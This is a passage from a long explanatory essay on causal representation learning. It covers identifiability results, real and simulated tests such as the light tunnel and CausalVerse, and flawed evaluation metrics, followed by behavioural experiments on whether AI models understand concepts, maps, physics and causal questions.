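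The proof also gives a method, which starts with the variables that have no latent causes. For each data set, the learner computes the inverse of the covariance matrix and subtracts the inverse for ordinary data. The difference has rank 1 (it involves a single direction in the data) if the target has no causes, and rank 2 otherwise. After finding the variables without causes, the learner removes their directions from the data and looks for variables whose causes it has already found, and so on down the graph.

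If the interventions are only soft, one can still learn from the data which variables lie upstream of which, but not exactly which arrows connect them. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the theorem for perfect interventions to systems with more latent variables than observed ones, provided the noise does not follow a bell curve.

The theorem could be applied to cells, where the latent variables would include protein concentrations and each intervention would use a different small molecule. Each molecule would have to completely disrupt exactly one mechanism. Squires and colleagues don't expect all small molecules to be so selective, so they suggest filtering for the ones that are. They also provide a statistical test of some consequences of the assumption.

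### Finding causes by training a classifier

Pixels are not linear functions of the positions of objects. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow g to be almost any smooth function that never gives two states the same picture. They still assume that the latent variables affect one another linearly, with Gaussian noise. They prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable is again enough to recover the variables and the causal graph, up to order and scale.

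Their algorithm learns to tell ordinary pictures from pictures taken after an intervention. To see why this can reveal causes, imagine pictures of two balls at heights z₁ and z₂. In ordinary pictures, the height of ball 2 depends on that of ball 1, with z₂ = z₁ + ε, where ε is a standard normal variable. In the intervention, someone places ball 2 at a random height with mean 1 and variance 1, regardless of where ball 1 is.

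We can now ask how much more probable a given picture is during the intervention than normally. The mechanism that places ball 1 is the same in both cases, and so is the camera, so both cancel out of the ratio. Only the two mechanisms for ball 2 remain:

log [P(x during the intervention) / P(x normally)] = −½(z₂ − 1)² + ½(z₂ − z₁)²

If ball 1 is at height 3 and ball 2 at height 1, the result is 2, so the picture is about 7.4 times as probable during the intervention as it is normally. If both balls are at height 3, the result is −2, and the picture is about 7.4 times as probable normally as it is during the intervention. The formula contains z₁ only because ball 1 normally affects ball 2, so anyone who could recover the formula from the pictures would also have found the causal arrow.

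The algorithm tries to do this in five steps:

1. A neural network, h, takes in a picture and gives out d numbers, which are candidates for the latent variables. They are arbitrary at first.
2. For each intervention i, the algorithm combines these numbers into a score of a fixed form, sᵢ(x) = αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ(x)² + γᵢhᵢ(x) + (wᵢ · h(x))², where αᵢ, βᵢ, γᵢ and the list of weights wᵢ are adjustable.
3. It converts the score into a probability that the picture comes from intervention i rather than from the ordinary data. Training adjusts the network and the other numbers to make these probabilities more accurate.
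4. Two penalties also influence the training. One discourages weights that would make the causal graph contain a loop, and the other favours graphs with few arrows.
5. After training, the researcher reads the latent variables from h and the arrows from the weights. If wᵢ gives a substantial weight to variable j, then j is a cause of i.

For the two balls, the correct score has α = −½, β = ½, γ = 1 and w = (−1, 1)/√2. The weight of −1/√2 on z₁ represents the arrow from ball 1 to ball 2.

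The guarantee depends on the fixed form of the score, because an ordinary classifier could separate the pictures equally well with internal features of any kind. With this form, the theorem guarantees that a perfectly trained network whose outputs also follow bell curves has found the true variables, up to order and scale. In a test on computer-drawn pictures of five balls, whose ten coordinates influenced one another, the recovered coordinates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, and the causal graph had about two errors.

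Even when the data determine the answer, training may not find it. Buchholz and colleagues report that their algorithm often fails if the interventions change a variable's variance but not its average, although their theorem covers that case. The theorem doesn't cover interventions that hold a variable at one fixed value, which is what do(X = x) means, and they show that a key step of their proof fails for these interventions. And if every intervention changes only the noise of a variable that has causes, any causal graph fits the data.

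### Exchanging one assumption for another

Theorists have since weakened several of these conditions, usually by adding new ones. Outside the laboratory, few events change exactly one mechanism. Even in the laboratory, many interventions are soft, meaning that they change how a variable responds to its normal causes without cutting it off from them. Biologists use RNA interference, for example, to reduce a gene's activity in this way. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow soft changes to several mechanisms at once and don't require knowing which ones changed. They also let g be almost any smooth function that loses no information, and let the latent variables affect one another nonlinearly.

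Under these conditions, Ng and colleagues can still recover the whole causal graph if the noise takes one of certain forms, but they can't always separate a variable from its direct causes. In a chain where z₁ affects z₂ and z₂ affects z₃, the learner may find a mixture of z₂ and z₃ instead of z₃ alone. For this chain, their result also requires at least thirteen environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, whereas Squires and colleagues need only four data sets for three latent variables.

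*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) does without interventions by assuming that the latent variables are discrete. One application is school tests, where a pupil either has or hasn't mastered each skill and each question depends on only a few skills. Rotation is no longer possible, because if z₁ and z₂ can each be only 0 or 1, their sum has three possible values. Someone could still replace z₂ with a variable such as "has mastered exactly one of the two skills", but then a question that requires only the second skill would seem to depend on two variables instead of one.

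Zhang and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, the test results determine the skills up to relabelling, except in a negligible set of cases. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, since their procedure only narrows the causal graph down to a set of graphs that imply the same independences. It might show that two skills are connected but not which one helps pupils learn the other.

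They also argue that discrete variables have a more stable meaning. Suppose a method recovers a pupil's ability as 0.7 on a continuous scale. That number means nothing until someone fixes the units, and a pass mark on the same scale would be just as arbitrary. A discrete variable such as "has mastered fractions" doesn't depend on a choice of units or pass mark.

Recovering the variables isn't always enough to predict what will happen under new conditions. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that two models can agree about every condition in the data and still disagree about one outside it. To find out when this can happen, they take the logarithm of the ratio between the latent variables' probabilities under each condition and under a reference condition, much as the classifier does for pictures. Suppose a biologist knows that the log ratios for two drugs add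 up when a cell receives both. Data on each drug alone would then be enough to predict what the combination does, but they wouldn't be enough if the drugs might interact in some unknown way.

### Variables without names

A method that recovers the right variables still leaves them unlabelled. Its output might show that variable 3 affects variable 7, but a person has to work out that variable 3 is the height of a ball. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat this as a problem of transferring names. They imagine a person with a knob for each of their concepts, such as colour or size, and a display of the machine's variables. If turning the size knob changes only one variable, the person can call that variable "size".

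Marconato and colleagues set two conditions for a successful transfer. Each of the machine's variables must respond to only one of the person's concepts, and as that concept's value increases, the variable must on average either keep rising or keep falling. Many researchers aim only for variables that respond to a single factor, which they call disentanglement. Marconato and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because a variable could depend on size alone but number the sizes in a scrambled order. Nobody could then tell what a change from 4 to 5 meant.

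The variables in Buchholz and colleagues' theorem differ from the true ones only in order and scale, so they can't be scrambled like this. But the true variables may not correspond to any human concept, so a completely correct causal representation can still be unintelligible to the person who has to use it. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple. Most people don't understand the biological processes that make it look ripe, and redness, which nearly everyone understands, is not one of those causes. Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" to explain a diagnosis that a patient would want in other terms.

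Naming the variables during training is not a reliable solution. In one experiment that Marconato and colleagues describe, researchers used labelled pictures to train a network to report the shape and size of a figure. From these reports alone, another program could predict better than chance whether the figure was nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. The variables named "shape" and "size" also carried information about position, so their names were misleading.

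Suppose a system has the right variables and arrows and uses them to predict what will happen when someone moves a ball. On a model-based account of understanding, it has a good claim to understand that small world, even if its variables have no names and no one can interpret them. The missing names make the system harder to explain, but they don't count against its understanding.

The classifier only sorts pictures. Researchers can extract a causal graph from it afterwards, but the system would have a world model that guides its behaviour only if it planned or predicted with the variables it found. The choice of variables also depends on which changes the learner has seen. If a fork and its knife always move together in the data, one variable for the pair may fit as well as two.

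People also supply the assumptions that make the answer unique, such as linear relations or interventions that each affect one variable. Freeborn's network likewise found the orbit of Mars after he had built in the shape that Kepler discovered. If the assumptions are false, the algorithm will still produce variables and arrows, and its output may not show that they are wrong.

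## Tests of causal representation learning on real and simulated systems

Researchers can catch such mistakes only in a system whose true variables they already know. Most simulate a system that satisfies their own method's assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical system simple enough that a method meant for real data should work on it.

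### The light tunnel

The light tunnel is a long box containing a lamp, a camera, several light sensors and two polarizers, which are filters that pass light vibrating in one direction. A computer sets the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarizers. These five inputs are the latent variables that a method has to find, mainly from the camera's pictures.

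The physics is well understood. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness settings until the camera is overexposed. The polarizers scale the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles and β allows for light that leaks through even when the polarizers are crossed. Leaving the leak aside, turning one polarizer 60 degrees away from the other cuts the light to a quarter. The dimming depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polarizers' frames form a halo around the edge of the picture, and each polarizer's position can be worked out from it.

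Gamella and colleagues checked that the pictures contain enough information to recover the inputs by training a small network on 5,000 of them, labelled with the true inputs. On 500 new pictures, its predictions had an R² of 0.976. R² is the share of a variable's variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Causal representation learning has to find the inputs without labels, which is much harder.

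Real pictures also contain noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors make small errors, and the polarizers' positions affect how much the flicker and errors matter. To test the effect of this noise, Gamella and colleagues built a simulator that takes the same five inputs and always returns the same picture for the same settings.

### The contrastive method

The researchers first tried the algorithm of Buchholz and colleagues, which learns by distinguishing ordinary pictures from pictures taken after an intervention. It received 10,000 ordinary pictures and another 10,000 for an intervention on each of the five inputs. The researchers had programmed the inputs to influence one another according to a linear causal model, as the method's theorem requires.

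One measure of success is the mean correlation coefficient. It pairs each true input with a different recovered variable, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total, and averages the strengths of the five correlations:

score = (|r₁| + |r₂| + |r₃| + |r₄| + |r₅|) / 5

A perfect method scores 1. The algorithm scored 0.891 on the simulated pictures, close to the 0.94 that Buchholz and colleagues had reported for computer-drawn balls, but only 0.285 on the real pictures. A correlation of 0.891 accounts for about 79% of an input's variation, and a correlation of 0.285 accounts for about 8%.

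The other measure, the structural Hamming distance, counts the differences between the recovered causal graph and the true one. It was 2.0 for the simulated pictures and averaged 7.6 for the real ones. Gamella and colleagues kept as many of the strongest arrows as the true graph has, so every misplaced arrow counts twice, once as missing and once as extra. The algorithm therefore misplaced one arrow in the simulation and an average of nearly four in the real tunnel. Anyone using it on an unfamiliar system wouldn't know how many arrows to keep. On the real pictures, the algorithm also produced very different graphs from five random starting points.

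Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise. It has to detect small shifts in the latent variables, and noise may hide them. Their conclusion is plausible, since the method assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same picture. But the simulator also smooths out fine details of the halo, so noise isn't the only difference between the two sets of pictures. Adding realistic noise to the simulated pictures would test the conclusion more directly.

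### Methods that use several views or a film

Gamella and colleagues also tested a multiview method, which is designed to find what two kinds of measurement have in common. They first paired the pictures with readings of the lamp's electric current and of the light in front of and between the polarizers. These readings depend on the three colours but not on the polarizers' angles. The method recovered the colours fairly well, with R² scores of about 0.8 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.9 for blue.

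The researchers then paired the pictures with a sensor that measures one polarizer's angle almost exactly. This should have been easier, but the R² for the angle was only about 0.4. The network that reads the pictures had failed to pick up the angle, although the same network reached 0.993 when they trained it on the right answers. They suggest that colour is easier to find because a digital picture already stores red, green and blue separately. The scores were similar in the simulation, so noise can't be the main problem.

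The last method, CITRIS, learns from a sequence of pictures with occasional interventions and is told which input each intervention changed. Gamella and colleagues trained it on 80,000 pictures. The variables it assigned to an input should predict that input and no other, but their average R² was 0.092 for the right input, while the highest R² for a wrong one was 0.620. The simulation gave similar figures, 0.120 and 0.636. Gamella and colleagues could not explain these results.

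The researchers stress that a method that fails in such a controlled setting will probably fail in messier ones, but success here doesn't show that it will work elsewhere. The tunnel also can't show whether real causes follow a linear model or any other, because the researchers programmed the relations between the inputs.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* originally stated in its abstract that the methods "are expected to work" on the tunnel and that all of them failed. The paper was revised after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and its abstract now says that the methods fail to recover the inputs "consistently". This is a fairer description because the multiview method partly succeeded with the colours.

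### Later work on the tunnel

Newer representation-learning methods seem to have no published results on the tunnel's picture test. Most later studies give the learner the variables as separate measurements and report much better results. The algorithm in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) received 40,000 rows, each containing the three brightness settings and seven sensor readings. The rows were labelled by experiment, but not by which colour each experiment had changed. The algorithm found all 23 true arrows and added four false ones.

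The polarizers are harder even when their angles are given, because their effect depends on both angles at once. On six variables that include them, the best version of the method in *EML-CD* (2026) found only a third of the true arrows, though it added no false ones. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses the tunnel's pictures, but it represents them with features from CLIP, an existing general-purpose image network, and doesn't try to recover the inputs.

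These tasks differ too much from the picture test for a direct comparison. Still, the results suggest that finding the causal arrows is often manageable once someone has supplied the variables, and that the main difficulty is getting the variables from pixels.

### High scores without recovery

Researchers also need to know whether a high score means that a method has succeeded. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and a related field. The most common measure was the mean correlation coefficient, used in 25 papers, while nine relied on R². To test the measures, Joshi and colleagues constructed artificial "recovered" variables whose exact relation to the true ones was known. Every common measure gave a misleading score in at least one ordinary setting.

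R² does not distinguish separate variables from mixed ones. In the example of the ball whose size and brightness vary independently, the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ each mix the two. Together they still determine size and brightness exactly, so R² is 1. The mean correlation coefficient is sensitive to the mixing and is only 0.71 for this pair.

But it stops noticing when the true variables are correlated. Suppose a method returns

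v₁ = size + 0.8 × brightness,  v₂ = 0.8 × size + brightness

where size and brightness each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with each other. The formula that Joshi and colleagues derive gives a score of

(1 + 0.8ρ) / √(1.64 + 1.6ρ)

If size and brightness are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the score is 0.78. If big balls tend to be bright, with ρ = 0.9, the score is 1.72/√3.08, or 0.98. The method mixes the variables in the same way in both cases, but in the second, v₁ correlates well with size mainly because brightness is itself correlated with size. Even a method that returned size + brightness twice, and so lost all information about how the two differ, would score 0.97.

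This weakness is especially serious for causal research, because variables that affect one another are usually correlated. Such correlations can also make R² misleading. In the tunnel, the multiview method's shared variables for colour predicted the second polarizer's angle with an R² of about 0.64, although the lamp and sensor readings it had to match contain no information about the angle. This happened because the programmed causal model made the angle depend partly on the same things as the colours.

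Joshi and colleagues found other problems with the mean correlation coefficient. It can be perfect when a method has recovered only one variable out of ten, because it scores only the pairs it can match. It can also be high by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many recovered variables as test examples, because with so many candidates, some will happen to resemble each true variable. They therefore recommend publishing a random representation's score next to the method's own score. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* proposes a newer measure, T-MEX, which also fails some of Joshi and colleagues' tests.

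Their artificial variables don't show how often real methods produce inflated scores. Chance matches can have added very little to the tunnel scores, because there were only five recovered variables and thousands of pictures. Correlated inputs may have raised the contrastive method's score of 0.891 on the simulated pictures, but inflation can't explain a score as low as 0.285.

### Simulated scenes with more variables

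Another worry is that the tunnel's five inputs are too few to represent the problems people care about. For *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built 24 simulated scenes with about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos. The scenes include balls rolling up slopes, robots handling objects and traffic in different cities, and some have more than a hundred latent variables. The researchers know the true values of all the variables because they generated the scenes.

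The study tested four methods on three simple physics scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light bending through a material. The table gives the averages, along with those of a network trained on the true answers. The contrastive and multiview methods here are not the ones Gamella and colleagues tested.

| Method | Mean correlation coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
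| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive Learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods kept most of the information about the scene but didn't separate it into the true variables. This is expected for Contrastive Learning and Multiview, because in theory they are guaranteed to recover only blocks of variables. On two sets of videos, none of five other methods had a mean correlation coefficient above 0.26.

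These scores may be low partly because Chen, Deng and colleagues deliberately used data that broke some of the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change, for example, needs at least 2n + 1 different views of a scene to separate n changing variables, but it had only four. Its score clearly improved when the researchers generated a new version of the spring scene with enough views. When they gave it the wrong labels for the scenes, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. Breaking a method's assumptions can therefore make its results much worse in practice. However, CausalVerse has no sensor noise, which Gamella and colleagues blame for the contrastive method's failure, so it can't be used to test whether a method would handle that problem.

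### Predicting how cells respond

Biology is one of the fields where researchers most hope to use these methods, because a cell's gene activity presumably reflects a smaller number of underlying processes. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (Jiang, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces CITE-VAE, a method for finding such processes and following them over time. It separates processes that respond to an intervention from those that don't.

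The first test of the method used computer-drawn objects with eleven known factors, such as position, rotation and colour. Comparing the recovered variables with the true ones gave an R² of 0.96 for the responsive factors and nearly 1 for the others. The next test used human stem cells in which biologists had disabled one of 23 genes. For each gene, the method was trained on cells with one of the other 22 disabled, then had to predict gene activity at several times after that gene was disabled.

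Nobody knows the true latent processes in these cells, so Jiang and colleagues could score only the predicted gene activity. For the genes that respond most to interventions, CITE-VAE's predicted changes correlated at 0.69 with the measured changes, compared with 0.62 for the best rival. Elastic Net, a simple linear method with no latent causes, had no usable score on this measure. However, it was slightly better than CITE-VAE at picking out the responsive genes (0.625 against 0.617) and had a smaller average error over all genes (0.011 against 0.033).

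Predicting the effect of a new intervention is better evidence of causal knowledge than predicting more data of the same kind. But CITE-VAE's lead is small and depends on the measure, and a model with mixed-up latent variables might predict equally well. Jiang and colleagues also show a map in which the latent variables form a separate cluster for each disabled gene. This is weak evidence that the variables are real, because the part of the method that calculates them receives the identity of the disabled gene as input. A stronger test would match one variable to a known process, disrupt that process in new cells, and check whether only that variable and its effects change.

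### What the failures count against

None of these results refutes the identifiability theorems, which guarantee recovery only if their assumptions hold and the data are unlimited. The failures most clearly show the limits of current methods. The tunnel is an unlikely cause, because a small network trained on the true input values could recover all five inputs from the images. The contrastive method apparently failed because real images violated one of its assumptions. The other two methods also failed in a noise-free simulation, so their training procedures or the amount of data may be at fault. However, Gamella and colleagues tested only one method from each family and favoured methods whose code they could obtain.

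Flawed benchmarks are part of the reason the methods looked so promising beforehand. Researchers often tested a method on data made to suit it, and the usual scores can overstate how well a method works. These flaws give more reason to doubt the reported successes than the failures.

The results also raise a concern about the whole programme, which aims to build systems that cope with new conditions. No real system satisfies a theorem's assumptions exactly, and if a modest departure from them can reduce a score from 0.89 to 0.29, the theorem is a poor guide to how the method will perform outside the laboratory. Gamella and colleagues think that the theory is already quite advanced and that researchers have neglected the engineering. They may be right, but the programme's practical value will remain unproven until a method passes a test like theirs.

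Causal representation learning is meant to solve a real problem. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, trained a network to predict two yes-or-no variables, A and B. In ordinary data B always copied A, and B was easier to detect. The network got A right 99.97% of the time on such data, but only 58.56% of the time when an intervention set B at random, even though its training data included 400 examples of that intervention. They reduced such drops in accuracy by forcing the network's features for A and B to be independent in the interventional examples. Their method requires people to name and label the variables and know which causes which, so it avoids the hardest part of causal representation learning.

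The developers of the most capable AI systems in use have not relied on causal representation learning either. They don't tell their networks what the causal variables are or supply a separate intervention for each one. High performance on a wide range of tasks therefore doesn't require a method designed to find causal variables. The systems may still have causal knowledge, since Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to any sufficiently robust agent, however its developers trained it.

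## Behavioural experiments on whether AI systems understand

Researchers can test what a system has learned by giving it tasks and seeing where it fails. On an ability-based account, such experiments measure understanding itself, while on a model-based account they provide evidence of it. When we set exams for people, we assume that someone who answers a few good questions about a subject can usually answer the others too. Several experiments suggest that this is a poor assumption about AI systems.

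### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, instead of seven, will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and in every haiku they write. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people's misunderstandings are few and regular, so a teacher can rule them out with a handful of questions, which the paper calls a keystone.

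More exactly, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⟹ f = f*

and no smaller part of S would do. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would have. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham settlements known as Potemkin villages. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when it had to use the scheme, and then recognized that its words didn't rhyme.

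The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, using a definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly then had to classify examples of it, generate an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

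| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% | 23.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-R1) |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying, because guessing would get half of those yes-or-no questions right. This makes some sense, because a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would get 27.5% wrong, and doubling that gives the 55% it didn't know. But they didn't double the other two rates, so classifying looks like the models' worst task even though they made the fewest errors on it.

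*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply. That is a good objection to the theory. The student who could say only that carbon dioxide causes global warming is an example, and if she exists, a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also criticizes the study for having no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people make them. The post makes an error of its own in undoing the doubling. It halves all three rates, and so reports 20% errors for generating and editing instead of 40%.

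These objections weaken the theory more than they weaken the results. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and the models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. Even the critic doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

Some models also gave inconsistent answers. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time. The rate was only 1.5% for o3-mini, a model that works through problems in writing before it answers, so the fault isn't common to all language models.

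In a second procedure, models wrote and answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded their own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Across all models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The researchers' claim that their published rate is a lower bound on misunderstanding is doubtful, because they also asked each model to write slightly wrong answers. A model that accidentally wrote a right answer and graded it correctly would count as having failed.

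Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of late 2026, but a related gap persists in some newer work. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognize what a character in a story knows or believes with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model got 99.4% of the recognition questions right but 27.5% of the behaviour questions. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the task. On two other sets, it was small or even reversed for some models, and changing how the models worked on the questions closed part of the gap.

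### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can also perform almost perfectly on the task it was trained for and fail on a slight variation. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built routes through Manhattan from taxi records and trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the next move. Each route listed a start, a destination and the direction of every move. The networks were never given a map, but the routes implied one, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100% of predicted moves were legal, and a network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

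Making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a map, as the researchers show with a simple game. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A more demanding test uses two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, so any sequence of moves that can follow one can also follow the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A few random errors wouldn't explain this, because correct routes with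 errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

Detours exposed the weakness of the network trained on shortest routes. When the researchers replaced just 1% of its moves with other legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to about two-thirds. The network trained on wandering routes coped much better. It still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three-quarters of its moves at random, and 51% when they always chose the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

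Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map, but this was wrong for the network trained on wanderings. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that network's internal activity and found an accurate map that it used to choose its moves. Its illegal moves came mainly from losing track of its position on the map, especially late in a ride when the destination was still far away, which almost never happened in its training. Beckmann and colleagues also repeated the test that used pairs of routes, keeping the routes fixed but moving the destination farther away. The score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the network still correctly tracked which intersection it had reached in 99.8% of cases, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the rest of the journey.

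The networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. In one of them, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the current position for only 13% of intersections, compared with 99.6% in the network trained on wanderings. Both kinds of network failed on detours, and nobody could tell from the routes alone that the one trained on wanderings had a good map.

The same caution applies to a test that Vafa and colleagues ran on language models. In their puzzles, three people sit in three seats, and clues narrow down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it should have accepted the same further statements after each set, and it scored only 0.21 on this measure. The result shows that GPT-4 reasoned inconsistently, but not that it had no representation of the seats.

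### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where planets would be without knowing about the force that moves them, which suggests a similar experiment. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on planets, to see what law it would follow in new cases. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program that searches for simple formulas found a different law in the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Another was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when applied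 to a simple method that received the true masses and positions, so the task was possible.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that a network may learn only as much of the world as its training task requires. They had a network trained on the board game Othello reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one.

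They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor, although models like these can state Newton's law. However, the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognize the problem.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the orbit network's failure to its input. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to show that symbol 3,000 lies next to symbol 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. When the new network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but when it was given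 only two, it encoded the gravitational force.

The reason is that, over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which gravity determines. A network that sees only r(t) and r(t − Δt) can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to a. By restricting it to two positions, Liu and colleagues supplied part of Newton's insight, much as Freeborn supplied part of Kepler's.

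The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because it could average out errors over many positions. Anyone choosing between them by score would therefore have picked the ellipse-fitting network. Liu and colleagues expect the force-computing network to cope better with situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

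### Questions about cause and effect

By 2023, language models scored very high on some causal questions, but many of these concerned familiar pairs such as altitude and temperature, where a model could repeat what it had read. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made recall less useful. Its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions cover Pearl's three levels, and each describes a small imaginary world with its causal relations and probabilities, some of them contrary to common sense. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. It reached 70% when the prompt led it through drawing the causal graph, identifying the level of the question and choosing a formula.

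Corr2Cause, another test from 2023, measures whether models can infer causes from observations. A question might state that A and B are unrelated but that each is related to C, as with the two coins and the bell. The model must then judge whether a particular causal claim must follow. Jin, Liu and colleagues scored 17 models with F1, a measure that is high only if a model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, compared with 20 for guessing. Extra training greatly raised some models' scores, but those scores dropped again when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

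*Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports a Corr2Cause score of 33 for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, and 48 when the model first had to turn the statements into a graph. These scores are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are far better at formal reasoning. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the questions supply the variables and all the relevant facts. By contrast, a doctor who reads that treated patients survive more often has to notice without prompting that healthier patients may have been the ones who got the treatment.

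### New games and open conjectures

Recent systems have succeeded at tasks where recall is little help. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

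This is good evidence of an ability to learn the effects of actions, which is knowledge at the level of intervention. However, the 100% result reflects both the model and the adapted setup.

AI systems have also proved famous conjectures. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximately optimal solutions to many problems. Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted a formal version. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

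No such system could have looked up its proof the way Block's machine looks up its replies, because nobody had written one. Trying steps at random wouldn't work either, because the number of possible proofs grows enormously with length. On an ability-based account, these systems have a strong claim to understand the mathematics they used. A model-based account would also require evidence of how they found the proofs, because Lean checks only that each step follows.

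### A benchmark for scientific understanding

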